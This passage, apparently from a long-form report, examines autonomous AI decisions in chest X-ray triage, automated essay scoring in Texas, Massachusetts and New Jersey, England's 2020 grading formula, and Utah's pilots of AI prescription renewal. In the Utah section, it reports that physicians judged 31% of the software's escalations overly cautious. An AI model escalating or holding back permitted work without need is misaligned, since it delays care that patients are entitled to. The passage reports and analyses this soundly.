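Suppose a hospital takes 10,000 chest X-rays with the same mix as in that study, about 6,280 abnormal and 3,720 normal. The researchers tested thresholds with sensitivities from 98.0% to 99.9%. A stricter threshold clears fewer films, so the lower clearance rate should correspond to the higher sensitivity.

| Sensitivity | Normal films cleared | Abnormal films reported as normal | Films left for radiologists |
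|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 911 | 6 | 9,083 |
| 98.0% | 1,960 | 126 | 7,914 |

With the looser threshold, radiologists read 1,169 fewer films, but 120 more abnormal films get a normal report, about one for every ten films they no longer read. Many of the 120 would show something trivial, such as an old scar, and a few might show a tumour.

Radiologists also miss abnormalities. The original radiology reports called 158 of the 1,231 abnormal films unremarkable, which would be about 806 in the hospital of 10,000. The software's 126 misses are not an alternative to these 806, because radiologists would still read the other 7,914 films and miss some abnormalities there. The 126 would add to the radiologists' misses, except where a radiologist would have missed the same film.

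When the researchers set the software to the same sensitivity as the radiology reports, its misses were on average worse for the patient than those in the reports. Louis Plesner, the lead author, told RSNA that this was probably because radiologists take the patient's situation into account and the software does not. He concluded that software needs a higher sensitivity than a radiologist before it reports films alone.

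The saving also depends on who comes in for an X-ray. If only 500 of the 10,000 films were abnormal, as might happen in a screening programme, the looser threshold would clear about 5,000 normal films and ten abnormal ones, provided the software stayed equally accurate. This helps to explain why the share of films sorted by software ranged from 15.0% to 99.8% in the 11 studies Vasilev and colleagues reviewed. The software in the study at the top of that range missed 1,011 of 3,033 abnormal films, although its overall accuracy was 99.9%.

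Vasilev and colleagues conclude that such systems are ready for clinical practice, but their evidence is weaker than that suggests. Only two of the 11 studies tested software on films as they arrived. Vasilev led one of the two, which reported no false alarms in 575,549 films, a result so good that an independent group needs to confirm it.

### A silent trial in five hospitals

In a silent trial, software runs on live cases but its output doesn't affect care, so no patient is exposed to its mistakes. The hospital can see how the software performs on images from its own machines and patients, including the badly positioned films that a curated test set may leave out. But a silent trial can't show how doctors would respond to the output or whether patients would be treated sooner.

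Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, ran a commercial program called Annalise CXR Enterprise for 12 months at five NHS hospital sites. The software classified 50,661 of 63,083 adult X-rays as abnormal and 12,422, or about 20%, as normal. Sensitivity was 97% and specificity 35%. Radiologists reported abnormalities in only 57% of the X-rays the software classified as abnormal, so they would have little reason to treat that label as a warning.

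Language-processing software had labelled the radiologists' reports normal or abnormal, and experts reviewed the cases where those labels disagreed with the image software. In 412 cases, the label was wrong. Without this check, those cases would have counted as errors by the image software. The experts also identified 31 clinically important misses, mostly findings that were subtle or partly hidden by other structures.

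Storey and colleagues put the rate of significant misses at 0.05%, or 31 out of 63,083 films. For a patient whose X-ray the software has called normal, the risk is 31 in 12,422, or about one in 400. At the overall rate, a health service that processed a million films a year would see about 490 significant misses. The true number could be higher, because the trial compared the software with radiologists' reports and would not have detected an abnormality that both missed.

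The researchers propose using the software to move films that are probably normal down the queue. A radiologist would still read them eventually, so if the software missed an abnormality, the result would usually be a delay for the patient. If the software issued the final report, perhaps no one would look at the film again until the patient became ill.

### Radiologists' objections and the replies

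At RSNA's 2025 meeting, two radiologists debated whether AI should interpret chest X-rays on its own. Warren Gefter argued that current models are not accurate or reliable enough. Saurabh Jha replied that doctors no longer use chest X-rays to make diagnoses, so reading them doesn't require a medical degree. In an informal poll, 68.4% of respondents sided with Gefter, according to RSNA's *AI and Chest X-Rays*. Jha's premise is hard to reconcile with the Danish study, in which some missed findings were serious enough that a radiologist would have phoned the referring doctor.

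Eun Kyoung Hong, a chest radiologist at Stanford, compared four models that write whole reports and found that radiologists would accept between 28% and 67% of the reports, depending on the model. The share of reports with invented content ranged from 5% to 55%. A hospital therefore has to test the product it plans to buy rather than rely on a result for "AI" in general.

These invented findings occur because a report-writing model produces text in sequence and relies more and more on what it has already written. An enlarged heart and fluid in the lungs often occur together, so a model that has reported the first may add the second even if the X-ray shows no fluid. *AI system curbs hallucinations in automated chest X-ray reports* (Page, 2026) describes a possible remedy from the University at Buffalo. The method hides one region of the image and checks whether the model still reports the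 same finding there. If it does, the finding probably came from patterns of wording rather than the image. The technique reduced errors on public datasets, but it is at an early stage.

Hong expects researchers to solve the problem of invented findings soon. The problem also matters less for software that only separates normal films from the rest, because that software doesn't describe findings. Her concern about rare disease applies both to this software and to software that does describe findings. A condition that appears in one film in 10,000 barely affects a program's overall sensitivity, so the program could miss every case of it and still have a sensitivity above 99%.

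Staff shortages are the main argument on the other side. The UK has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs, and an estimated 330,000 X-rays there have waited more than 30 days for a report, according to *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026). A patient in that queue could get a machine's report today or wait until next month for a radiologist's, and a cancer can grow during the wait.

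This is a strong argument for using software, but a weaker one for removing the last reader. MASAI cut readings by 44% while keeping a radiologist on every case. Hong cited a trial of nearly 12,000 chest X-rays in which an AI assistant cut reading time by 15%, from about 189 seconds to 160. In the Danish example, clearing films without a reader would remove 9% to 21% of them, and normal films are probably among the quicker ones to read. Removing the reader may therefore save little extra time in a hospital where most films are abnormal, but it would save much more in a screening programme, where most are normal.

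Nash and colleagues support autonomous reporting in principle, although UK rules currently require a human to sign each report. They note that the profession has not agreed on what "normal" means, since an X-ray that is unremarkable for an elderly patient with chronic lung disease might be worrying in a young adult. Even a correct "normal" report can mislead, because a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan however clear the X-ray looks.

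Hospitals would also lose their usual way of finding errors, which is to compare one radiologist's report with another's. Nash and colleagues suggest having radiologists read a random sample of the films the software clears. The sample would have to be large. If the five NHS hospitals had checked 5% of their 12,422 cleared films, radiologists would have read 621 films in a year and could have expected to find one or two significant misses. If the software's miss rate doubled, they could expect to find about three, which is too small a change to distinguish from chance.

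## Scoring students' essays and setting exam grades

Several US states now use software to score most of the writing in their school tests, in an arrangement like the one for chest X-rays. The software marks every answer, and its mark stands unless the answer goes to a person, so for most students it works autonomously. A cancer missed on a scan eventually becomes apparent, but no later event reveals the right mark for an essay. The only check is another marker, and trained markers often disagree.

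### How an engine arrives at a mark

Texas began using an automated engine in December 2023 to score the written answers in its STAAR state tests. Each reading test has one essay and two short answers. The essay earns up to six points for ideas and up to four for conventions such as spelling and grammar.

People have to mark some answers before a scoring engine can be trained. Texas started with 3,000 answers that went through two rounds of human scoring, according to The Texas Tribune. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* describes how the engine measures features of each answer, such as its grammar, spelling, sentence variety and meaning, and how statistical models learn which features go with which marks. Other engines use a language model to predict the mark from the text itself.

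When people score a Texas essay, two markers read it and their marks are added. The engine imitates them with two models, each of which gives a probability for every possible mark. Suppose the first model gives an essay a 10% chance of scoring 0 for conventions, a 60% chance of scoring 1 and a 30% chance of scoring 2, and the second gives 20%, 50% and 30%. The chance that the two marks total 2 is (0.1 × 0.3) + (0.6 × 0.5) + (0.3 × 0.2), or 39%. The chance of a 3 is 33%, and the other totals are less likely. The engine therefore reports a 2, even though there is a 61% chance of a different total.

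In Texas, another model estimates how likely the engine's mark is to match a human's. Answers in the lowest tenth by this estimate, called the confidence value, go to a person. Because the threshold is set by rank, it identifies the least certain answers but doesn't guarantee any particular accuracy for the rest.

People also mark answers with unfamiliar vocabulary or odd combinations of scores, plus a random tenth of answers as a check. They don't see the engine's mark, and their mark is final. Cambium, which runs the engine, uses part of the random sample to retrain it on the current year's answers and then rescores everything. In spring 2024 the engine alone scored about 72% of 9.7 million reading-test answers.

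Under simple rules, some essays, such as those that have eight words or fewer or mostly copy the passage, get a zero with no human review. In 2024 these rules applied to about 10% of essays, and to nearly 16% in third grade. The random check excludes these essays, so the state's accuracy figures don't cover them.

### Quadratic weighted kappa

The usual measure of agreement between two markers is quadratic weighted kappa. It penalises each disagreement by the square of its size, so a two-point gap counts four times as much as a one-point gap. It then compares the total penalty with the penalty that chance would produce:

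$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

*O* is the number of essays that the human marked *i* and the machine marked *j*. *E* is the number expected if each had given the same marks as before, but to essays chosen at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The table shows 100 invented essays with marks from 0 to 2.

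| | Machine: 0 | Machine: 1 | Machine: 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human: 0 | 24 | 5 | 1 | 30 |
| Human: 1 | 5 | 30 | 5 | 40 |
| Human: 2 | 1 | 5 | 24 | 30 |
| Total | 30 | 40 | 30 | 100 |

The two scores differ by one point on 20 essays and by two points on two essays. Squaring each difference gives a total penalty of 20 + (2 × 4) = 28. By chance alone, the scores would differ by one point on 48 essays and by two points on 18, for a penalty of 48 + (18 × 4) = 120. Kappa is 1 − 28/120, or 0.77, which most testing programmes would accept.

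Suppose the ten students whom the machine marked exactly one point too low are also the only ten who write in an unconventional style. Kappa is still 0.77. The average human and machine marks are also still the same, because other students gained the points these ten lost. Someone would have to look at the ten separately to notice the pattern.

The Texas results show that engine and human marks can differ often even when kappa is high. On the six-point mark for ideas, kappa between the engine and human markers ranged from 0.86 to 0.92 across the grades, but the engine matched the human total exactly on only 49% to 59% of essays. In sixth grade, the engine's mark differed from the human total by at least two points on about one essay in eight.

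Human markers agree with each other no more often than the scoring engine agrees with them. Two people who each scored sixth graders' ideas from 0 to 3 agreed 63% of the time, and the engine's two models matched the human markers 64% and 68% of the time. Replacing a second human marker with this engine would make little difference on average.

The engine's confidence value identifies answers that are difficult to score. When scoring tenth-grade essays for conventions, the engine matched human marks on 59% of randomly chosen essays but only 27% of essays it scored with low confidence.

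The Texas Education Agency also compared results by sex and family income, and for English learners and Black, Latino and white students. Kappa on essays was between 0.82 and 0.89 for every group. This is reassuring for those groups, but the comparison left out Asian American students and students with disabilities.

### The contested scores in Texas

Texas adopted the scoring engine after a 2023 redesign gave its tests six to seven times as many written answers. The state estimated that marking them all by hand would cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year. An agency representative told The Austin Chronicle that the net saving from 2023 to 2024 was about $9.8 million.

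Families and school districts can ask for a person to rescore an answer. The Dallas district submitted 5,420 tests in 2025, and 35% received a higher score. Because the district chose which tests to submit, this figure is not an error rate, and neither is the result for the 59 tests from one Dallas school. Suppose an engine marks 50 of 1,000 essays too low. Teachers reread the low-scoring essays and submit the 90 that look most unfairly scored, and 30 of those scores go up. A third of the contested scores have then risen, even though the engine marked only 5% of all the essays too low.

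Rescoring can also raise marks when nobody has made a mistake. In the 2024 random sample, two human markers gave different marks for ideas on 31% to 40% of essays, depending on the grade. If half of those differences favour the student, a new marker would raise the ideas mark on roughly 16% to 20% of essays. The new marker would give a lower mark on a similar share, but the Longview News-Journal reported that Texas does not lower scores on review. The rescoring figures therefore do not show how many students received too many points.

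The statewide trend fits this explanation. In 2025, there were 21,620 requests to rescore reading tests, and 28% of the scores had risen by that July. In 2026, there were 64,489 requests and more than 13,300 increases, or about 21%, according to KSAT's *STAAR rescoring requests triple after more Texas schools question computer grading* (2026). As districts submitted more tests, they probably included more with a weaker case for rescoring.

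State officials point out that fewer than 0.5% of all written answers on the reading tests had their scores changed. That figure is misleadingly low because it counts every uncontested answer as correctly scored. Most families see no reason to pay for a review or can't afford one. A review costs $50 unless the score rises, so Dallas would have paid about $176,000 for its 2025 requests if no scores had risen. A principal there doubted that parents at his school, most of whom have low incomes, would risk the fee themselves.

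People had given the original mark in 42% of the cases where it was raised in 2026, though they score only about a quarter of all answers. This suggests that replacing the engine with human markers would not end the disputes. It doesn't show that the engine marks better, because people get the harder answers.

The third-grade results are harder to explain. Of the roughly 450 third-grade tests that Dallas submitted for rescoring in 2025, 85% received higher scores, and nearly 40% rose by at least four points out of ten. Statewide, about 70% of the third-grade tests submitted received higher scores. Teachers may have chosen well which tests to submit, but a four-point change is far larger than the usual difference between markers. The agency told another district that rescoring changes reflect the natural variability of marking, which is a much more plausible explanation for one-point changes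 than for changes this large. The rules that give automatic zeros are worth checking because they affected third graders most in 2024.

Small errors also matter to schools, because the state grades them from A to F using test results. After Arlington's school district had its tests rescored, 38 campuses received higher scores in December 2025, and some moved from an F to a D. If a school receives five failing grades in a row, the state must close it or replace the district's elected board.

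### What the Texas court decided

Five school districts sued the state's education commissioner in August 2024 to stop him from publishing that year's school ratings, and 28 more joined them. They argued, among other things, that unexplained test results cast doubt on the scoring engine. A trial court blocked the ratings, but an appeals court reversed that decision on July 3, 2025, and dismissed the case against the commissioner.

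In *Morath v. Pecos-Barstow-Toyah Independent School District* (2025), the majority of the Fifteenth Court of Appeals held that the commissioner was immune from the suit unless he had acted outside the law. State law does not specify whether people or machines must mark the tests. It requires an independent committee of experts to find the tests valid and reliable, and the committee had done so. A partial dissent would have lifted the block on the ratings but let the districts seek more data before the court ruled on immunity.

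The districts' witnesses were school administrators, none of them an expert in testing. The state called several experts. One of them, Andrew Ho of Harvard, a member of the committee, attributed the weaker results to a real decline in achievement. The court found that the districts had offered no competent evidence against the engine. It also noted that a mark changed on rescoring shows that the machine and a person disagreed, but not which of them was right.

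The ruling settled whether Texas may use the engine, but it is weaker evidence of how well the engine works, because the court heard detailed expert testimony from only one side.

### A fault in Massachusetts

In 2025 a technical fault led a scoring engine in Massachusetts to misscore about 1,400 of 750,000 essays. *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap*, a Boston.com article, reports that in mid-July a teacher at an elementary school in Lowell compared students' essays with their preliminary scores and saw that they didn't match. A district official re-marked one essay and raised its score from zero to six out of seven. The school district told the state, and the testing contractor traced the fault and rescored the affected essays by early August.

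People had also been scoring 10% of the essays as a check on the machine. If the fault affected essays at random, about 140 of the 75,000 essays in that sample would have had bad scores. Ordinary disagreements between markers could easily number in the thousands in a sample that size. An analyst looking at overall agreement would therefore probably have missed the fault, whereas the teacher had the advantage of knowing how her students write.

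The state had also given districts the essays and scores before the results became final. This safeguard takes little effort to provide, but it depends on teachers having time to read essays in July. They would also need to check high scores as well as low ones, and they are unlikely to complain about a six that should have been a zero.

### New Jersey's first year

New Jersey introduced new tests in spring 2026, also run by Cambium. A spokesman said in Government Technology's *New Jersey to Use AI to Score Standardized Writing Tests* that the state had already been scoring about 90% of essays by machine alone. Cambium assumed in its proposal that people would score 25% of answers on the new tests, which would mean more human marking than before.

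The results are weak evidence of how well the engine performed. Statewide, 51.1% of students met the standard in English. In Newark the share fell from 41.7% to 35.7%, according to Chalkbeat's *State test scores for Newark are out* (2026). But the state changed the questions, the standards and the pass marks that year, so these figures don't show whether the scoring contributed to the fall. Officials warned against comparing the results with earlier ones.

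There is little public evidence about the scoring, and a technical report is not due until spring 2027. Migueis (2026) complains in *Science Scores Fall as NJ Board Questions Results of State Support Programs* that the 749-page vendor proposal did not show how scores had been checked.

Machine scoring did not bring quick results either. Students took the tests in April and May, but districts did not receive the scores until September 18, according to NJ Spotlight News' *Fewer than half of NJ third graders meet reading standards* (2026). Officials had spent the summer setting new pass marks, which takes time no matter how fast the essays are scored. The state expects to deliver the 2027 results by the end of June.

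Steve Beatty, president of the state's largest teachers' union, wants a person to re-mark the writing of any student who fails. This would catch some errors that a confidence threshold misses, because an engine can assign high confidence to a mark that leaves a student one point short of passing, where a one-point error does the most harm.

### Chatbots as markers

The state engines learn from thousands of marked answers to particular questions. A teacher who pastes an essay into a chatbot usually gives it no marked examples. Researchers at ETS, a large US testing organisation, tested roughly this use with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. They gave it 13,121 essays that students in grades 8 to 12 had written between 2015 and 2019, along with the scoring guide that human markers had used, but no marked examples.

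FutureEd's *New Evidence Affirms Teachers Should Go Slow Using AI to Grade Essays* reports that GPT-4o gave essays an average score of 2.8 out of 6, while human markers gave 3.7. The gap was about 1.1 points for Asian American students and 0.9 for white, Black and Hispanic students. Neither the model nor the markers were given the students' ethnicity.

One possible cause is that GPT-4o awarded only three 6s, the top mark, while the human markers awarded 732. Asian American students had the highest average in this set of essays, so a marker that avoided 6s would lower their marks more than other groups' even if it treated equally good essays alike. Comparing students whose essays received the same human mark would show whether this accounts for the whole gap.

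These results are dated, and newer models or a few marked examples in the prompt might remove the gap. The direction of the error also varies between systems. An older ETS engine, e-rater, tended to overmark essays by test-takers from Korea, China, Taiwan and Hong Kong. A school therefore can't assume that one model's results apply to another, and has to compare its own tool's marks with human marks.

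Students' use of AI has created another problem for the older engines. In an ETS study of essays for the GRE, a graduate admissions test, e-rater gave AI-written essays higher marks than human raters did. Hao (2026), in *AI-assisted Writing*, explains that the engine learned from human essays, in which good grammar and organisation usually accompany good reasoning. AI-written essays can be grammatical and well organised but poorly reasoned. The problem mainly affects homework, since supervised exams can keep AI tools out.

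The stakes are lower when a teacher uses a chatbot on practice work. Sarah Walker, an English teacher in Austin, told The Austin Chronicle that she thought she had used AI to score one set of practice essays, so that her students could see the kind of feedback it gives. A wrong mark on a practice essay does little harm as long as the teacher reads the essays too.

### England's exam grades in 2020

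In 2020 England used a formula to grade students who had not sat an exam. The government had cancelled that summer's exams because of the pandemic, but universities still needed A-level grades, which decide most admissions at 18. Ofqual, the exam regulator, asked schools for the grade each student would probably have achieved in each subject, and for a ranking of the students in that subject from strongest to weakest.

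The teachers' grades were generous. They would have raised the share of A and A* grades from about a quarter to more than a third, and students with strict teachers would have lost out to students with lenient ones. Ofqual wanted grades to mean the same as in other years, so it replaced most of the teachers' grades with the results of a statistical model. At its core was this formula:

$$P_k = C_k + r\,(q_k - p_k)$$

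*P* is the share of a school's students who would get grade *k* in a subject, and *C* is the share of the school's students who got that grade in the subject over the previous three years. The other terms adjust for a stronger or weaker year group. *q* is the share predicted from the earlier exam results of this year's students, based on national patterns, *p* is the same prediction for the school's past students, and *r* is the proportion of this year's students whose earlier results were available. Ofqual then assigned the grades to students in the order the school had ranked them, with some adjustment to keep national results steady.

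A hypothetical school has 20 mathematics students. In past years, 10% got an A, 30% a B, 40% a C and 20% a D, and nobody got an A*. This year's students have slightly better earlier results than past students had, which moves five percentage points from D to A. The school therefore gets three As, six Bs, eight Cs and three Ds. Because nobody at the school got an A* in past years, the top student gets an A even if she is the best mathematician the school has ever had. The bottom three students get Ds, although their teacher may have been sure they would all have earned Cs.

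When the results came out on August 13, nearly 40% of A-level grades were lower than the teachers' grades. Strong students at schools with weak records and students at recently improved schools were at particular risk of being marked down. In very small classes, where the statistics were unreliable, the model ignored the school's past results and used the teachers' grades, which were more generous. Private schools have more small classes, and the share of their grades that were A or A* rose by 4.7 percentage points, compared with about two points at comprehensive schools.

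Students who had lost university places protested, and Scotland had already abandoned a similar system. On August 17 the government gave every student the teacher's grade, or the calculated grade if that was higher. Some popular courses had filled by then. Roger Taylor, who chaired Ofqual, later told MPs that the fundamental mistake was believing the public would ever accept the system.

Ofqual's aim was reasonable, and its model did keep national results close to those of earlier years. But a system can get the national totals right and still give many students the wrong grade. A more accurate statistical model would have given fewer wrong grades, but it would still have faced the objection that a student's grade depended on how other people had done at the same school.

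This is a different kind of error from those in Texas and Massachusetts. Even a scoring engine that measures badly is measuring the student's own work, and a person can read the essay again. In England there was no exam paper to re-mark, and a student could not raise her calculated grade by showing that she was better at maths than earlier students at her school. She could sit an exam that autumn, but most university courses had started by then.

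## Prescribing and treating without a clinician's prior approval

England's calculated exam grades took effect without individual approval, but the government could still withdraw them four days later, which is impossible with an electric shock or a dose of insulin. Doctors have still let machines give shocks for decades and adjust insulin for about ten years. Utah has also authorised software to renew prescriptions autonomously and, more recently, to write first prescriptions for acne.

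### Defibrillators and insulin pumps

A public defibrillator records the heart's electrical activity through two pads on the chest, and within seconds its software determines whether a shock could correct the rhythm. It mainly checks for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping. On many models a bystander then presses a button to deliver the shock, but the button works only if the software has advised one, and few bystanders could judge a heart rhythm themselves. Fully automatic models deliver the shock after a warning, and an implantable defibrillator acts without anyone intervening.

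The chance of surviving ventricular fibrillation falls by roughly 7% to 10% with each minute that passes without a shock or chest compressions, so waiting for a doctor would usually be the most dangerous choice. The defibrillator's software is also easy to test, because manufacturers can run it on recorded rhythms that cardiologists have already labelled and count its mistakes. The American Heart Association's 1997 performance goals are a sensitivity above 90% for clear ventricular fibrillation and a specificity above 99% for normal rhythms.

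An automated insulin system connects a pump to a sensor under the skin, which estimates the wearer's glucose about every five minutes. The software can raise, lower or stop the insulin up to 288 times a day, far more often than any doctor could approve, so the doctor approves the settings instead of each change. Most systems also need the wearer to enter meals. A wrong sensor reading can lead the software to give too much insulin, which can kill. But new readings soon show whether the wearer's glucose is rising or falling, and a finger-prick test can check the sensor.

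Both machines do a narrow task, act on a signal they measure themselves, have known error rates, and work too fast for a doctor to approve each action. Renewing a lisinopril prescription is also a fairly narrow task, but the software can't measure the patient's potassium, nobody knows how often it makes serious mistakes, and a doctor usually has days to decide. The case for autonomous renewal therefore depends on doctors being scarce or slow.

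### Utah's regulatory sandbox

A regulatory sandbox is a time-limited agreement under which a state relaxes its rules so that a company can test a product under supervision. Utah normally lets only licensed professionals authorise prescriptions, but in October 2025 it signed a sandbox agreement that lets an AI run by Doctronic, a telehealth company, renew them. In the signed agreement, still titled *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026), the state's licensing division agreed not to act against Doctronic for these renewals, or to discipline physicians merely for being the named prescriber on them, provided the physicians have no direct contact with the patient. The waiver covers only state licensing rules, so patients can still sue and federal law still applies.

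The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can end the agreement at any time. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the first term may last up to 12 months, and the office may then grant up to two 12-month extensions. Doctronic's first term ends in October 2026, and any extension requires a new decision. The office says it makes such agreements mainly to gather evidence on whether a rule needs updating.

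### From identity check to pharmacy

If the woman who takes lisinopril asks Doctronic instead of her clinic for a renewal, the agreement requires the company to tell her she is dealing with AI. An outside service checks her identity, and she photographs her pill bottle so the software can match the name and read the drug and dose. The software then looks up her latest prescription through Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed drugs. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it sends the case to a Utah-licensed physician.

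The software then asks why she takes the drug, how well it works, and whether she has had side effects, allergies, new symptoms or recent illnesses. It also checks her other medicines for interactions and asks whether she has had the recommended blood tests. If the answers fit its guidelines, it can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It escalates complex or worrying cases, and she can ask for a physician at any point. It is not allowed to change a dose or start a new drug.

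The pharmacist receives an order labelled as coming from an AI system and can refer it to a Doctronic physician. Doctronic charges $4 per renewal, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* (Becker's Hospital Review).

The software can renew only about 190 listed drugs, none of them injectables or controlled substances such as opioids. The list in the agreement includes lisinopril and spironolactone, and doctors normally check potassium and kidney function in patients who take both. This is hard to reconcile with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), which describes the list as excluding drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

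The memorandum also acknowledges that a pharmacy record lacks recent laboratory results. The software could receive information about the spironolactone from that record or from the woman herself and still have no data on the rise in her potassium since spring. Her safety would then depend on whether the combination alone triggers an escalation.

The office considered requiring access to the patient's full medical record for renewal. It decided that this would exclude too many people without a regular doctor, who make up 22.1% of Utah adults by one estimate. It recommended instead that Doctronic encourage patients to link their records or take a free telehealth appointment, and that it record the reason if they decline both.

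The office proposed stricter conditions for some riskier drugs. The software would have to ask about bleeding before each renewal of apixaban, a blood thinner, and the patient would have to see a physician after about 90 days. The office also wanted to remove flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and the state has since done so.

### Three stages of review

The agreement gives the software more autonomy in stages. A physician reviews every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every renewal after it has gone to the pharmacy. From then on, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The first stage is therefore assistive, and the software becomes autonomous only in the second.

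Becker's Hospital Review reported in January 2026 that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication, but the signed agreement counts the first 250 patients across the whole pilot. The state has since changed the rule so that each medication group moves to the second stage separately, after 250 filled prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval. The drug list has at least nine classes. If these are the groups, physicians will have to approve at least 2,250 prescriptions before prescribing becomes autonomous for the whole list.

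Accounts of the second stage also differ. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company plans to check 10% of cases, but the signed agreement requires physicians to review them all. Suppose the software renews 1,000 prescriptions a month and gets one seriously wrong. A full review would give a physician the chance to catch every such error, while a 10% sample would include one only every ten months on average. Even a full review may come too late if the patient has already taken the tablets.

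The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure at each stage, such as how often physicians agree with the software, but sets no pass marks.

### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published results for the pilot's first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. They agreed with 69% of the escalations and judged the other 31% overly cautious.

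At these rates, 1,000 requests would produce the following results:

| Software's output | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Renew (720) | 655 | 65 needed more information |
| Escalate (280) | 193 | 87 were overly cautious |

The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has begun an independent review. Neither TechTarget nor Fierce Healthcare gives the number of cases, and Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. Without the number, readers can't tell how precise the 91% is. If it came from 100 renewals, the true rate could plausibly be from 84% to 95%. With 1,000 renewals, the range would be about 89% to 93%.

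When the first physician wanted more information, a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two approved the renewal in 97% of cases. In the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, officials said that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. That is plausible, since human essay markers in Texas also disagreed with each other about as often as with the scoring engine. But the second physician saw only cases that the first had not approved, so a second opinion could only raise the agreement rate. In a fairer test, the second physician would also review a sample of the renewals that the first had approved.

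Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. This would mean moving the confidence threshold, which would prevent some of the 87 needless escalations but probably also some of the 193 justified ones. The 91% agreement rate might not hold for the adjusted version. The policy office said it would welcome a less overcautious system in the long term but was not rushing to make the change.

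### What 250 cases without a serious error can show

The earlier limit for a trial with no serious errors, about 3 divided by the number of cases, comes from a calculation called the rule of three. If the true rate of serious errors is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* cases is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

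$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With no serious errors in 250 cases, the upper limit on the serious error rate is 3/250, or 1.2%. A service that renewed a million prescriptions a year at that rate would make 12,000 serious errors. If there were none in the 1,250 cases that make up the first two stages of the original plan, the limit would fall to 0.24%, which is still 2,400 errors a year.

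Repeat renewals by the same patients weaken even this guarantee. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that many patients come back almost immediately to renew a second or third drug. Under the current rule, 250 prescriptions could come from far fewer than 250 people, so the cases would not be fully independent.

The cases may also miss dangerous drug combinations. The cardiovascular class contains nearly 40 drugs, so 250 prescriptions is an average of six or seven per drug. If the software mishandled the combination of lisinopril and spironolactone, the first stage might include no patient who takes both.

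About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it knew of no serious safety incidents. In cases where physicians disagreed with the software, Doctronic had rated the risk as minor to moderate at most. This is encouraging, but a licensed practitioner had to authorise every renewal at that stage, so the record reflects the software and the practitioner together. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential weaknesses, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

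### Agreement is not the same as a good outcome

Physicians assessed each renewal using the information the software had gathered. If the software failed to ask about a symptom, or the patient misunderstood a question, the physician usually could not have known. The 91% figure is therefore better evidence of the quality of the software's decisions than of the quality of its questions.

Software that matches ordinary practice might satisfy a regulator, but the match doesn't show that patients are safe, because a physician and a program can make the same mistake. A doctor who habitually renews lisinopril without checking potassium will agree with software that does the same. The policy office's memorandum acknowledges that clinics often process renewals in a queue, with limited review of recent tests.

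Doctronic's earlier study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits has a similar limitation. In its proposal to the state, the company reported that the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases and that its leading diagnosis matched in 81%. These visits were not for prescription renewals, and the figures measure only how often the AI agreed with clinicians. Oskowitz has said that the AI is "infinitely safer than a human doctor", according to Becker's Hospital Review. That claim needs evidence that the AI's patients came to harm less often than doctors' patients.

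Utah plans to track adherence and safety among patients who renew prescriptions through Doctronic, but three months into the program its policy office said it had no robust evidence of benefit. Researchers could look for such evidence by randomly assigning patients to renew through Doctronic or in the usual way, then comparing missed doses, blood test results and hospital admissions. Harm may also go unrecorded. Doctronic has to report any adverse outcome it learns about, but a patient who collapses from high potassium may never tell the company, and the hospital may not know that Doctronic renewed the prescription.

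### First prescriptions for acne

ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) reports that Nolla Health announced on October 5, 2026, that Utah had authorised a pilot of its app. The app can diagnose mild or moderate acne in adults and choose a first treatment, using facial photographs and answers to set questions. It can prescribe only creams and gels from approved treatment plans, such as tretinoin and azelaic acid. It must block patients who are pregnant or breastfeeding or have severe acne, or escalate their cases.

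*Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes the stages of review differently than Utah does. The state may be describing its general model for such pilots.

| Stage | ASCO AI in Oncology on Nolla | Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A physician approves each prescription for 100 patients | Two independent physicians approve every prescription |
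| 2 | The software prescribes for 500 patients, with daily review afterwards | The software prescribes, with weekly review afterwards |
| 3 | Physicians review a sample each week | Physicians review at least 10% each month |

Before a pilot enters the second stage, the state requires at least 95% agreement with physicians and no failure to stop an excluded patient "across hundreds of cases". One hundred patients would be too few to meet that condition. If physicians agreed with the software in 95 of 100 cases, the true agreement rate could plausibly be as low as 89%. If the software should have stopped all 100 patients and did, its true failure rate could still be 3%, and it could be higher if only some of the 100 were excluded patients.

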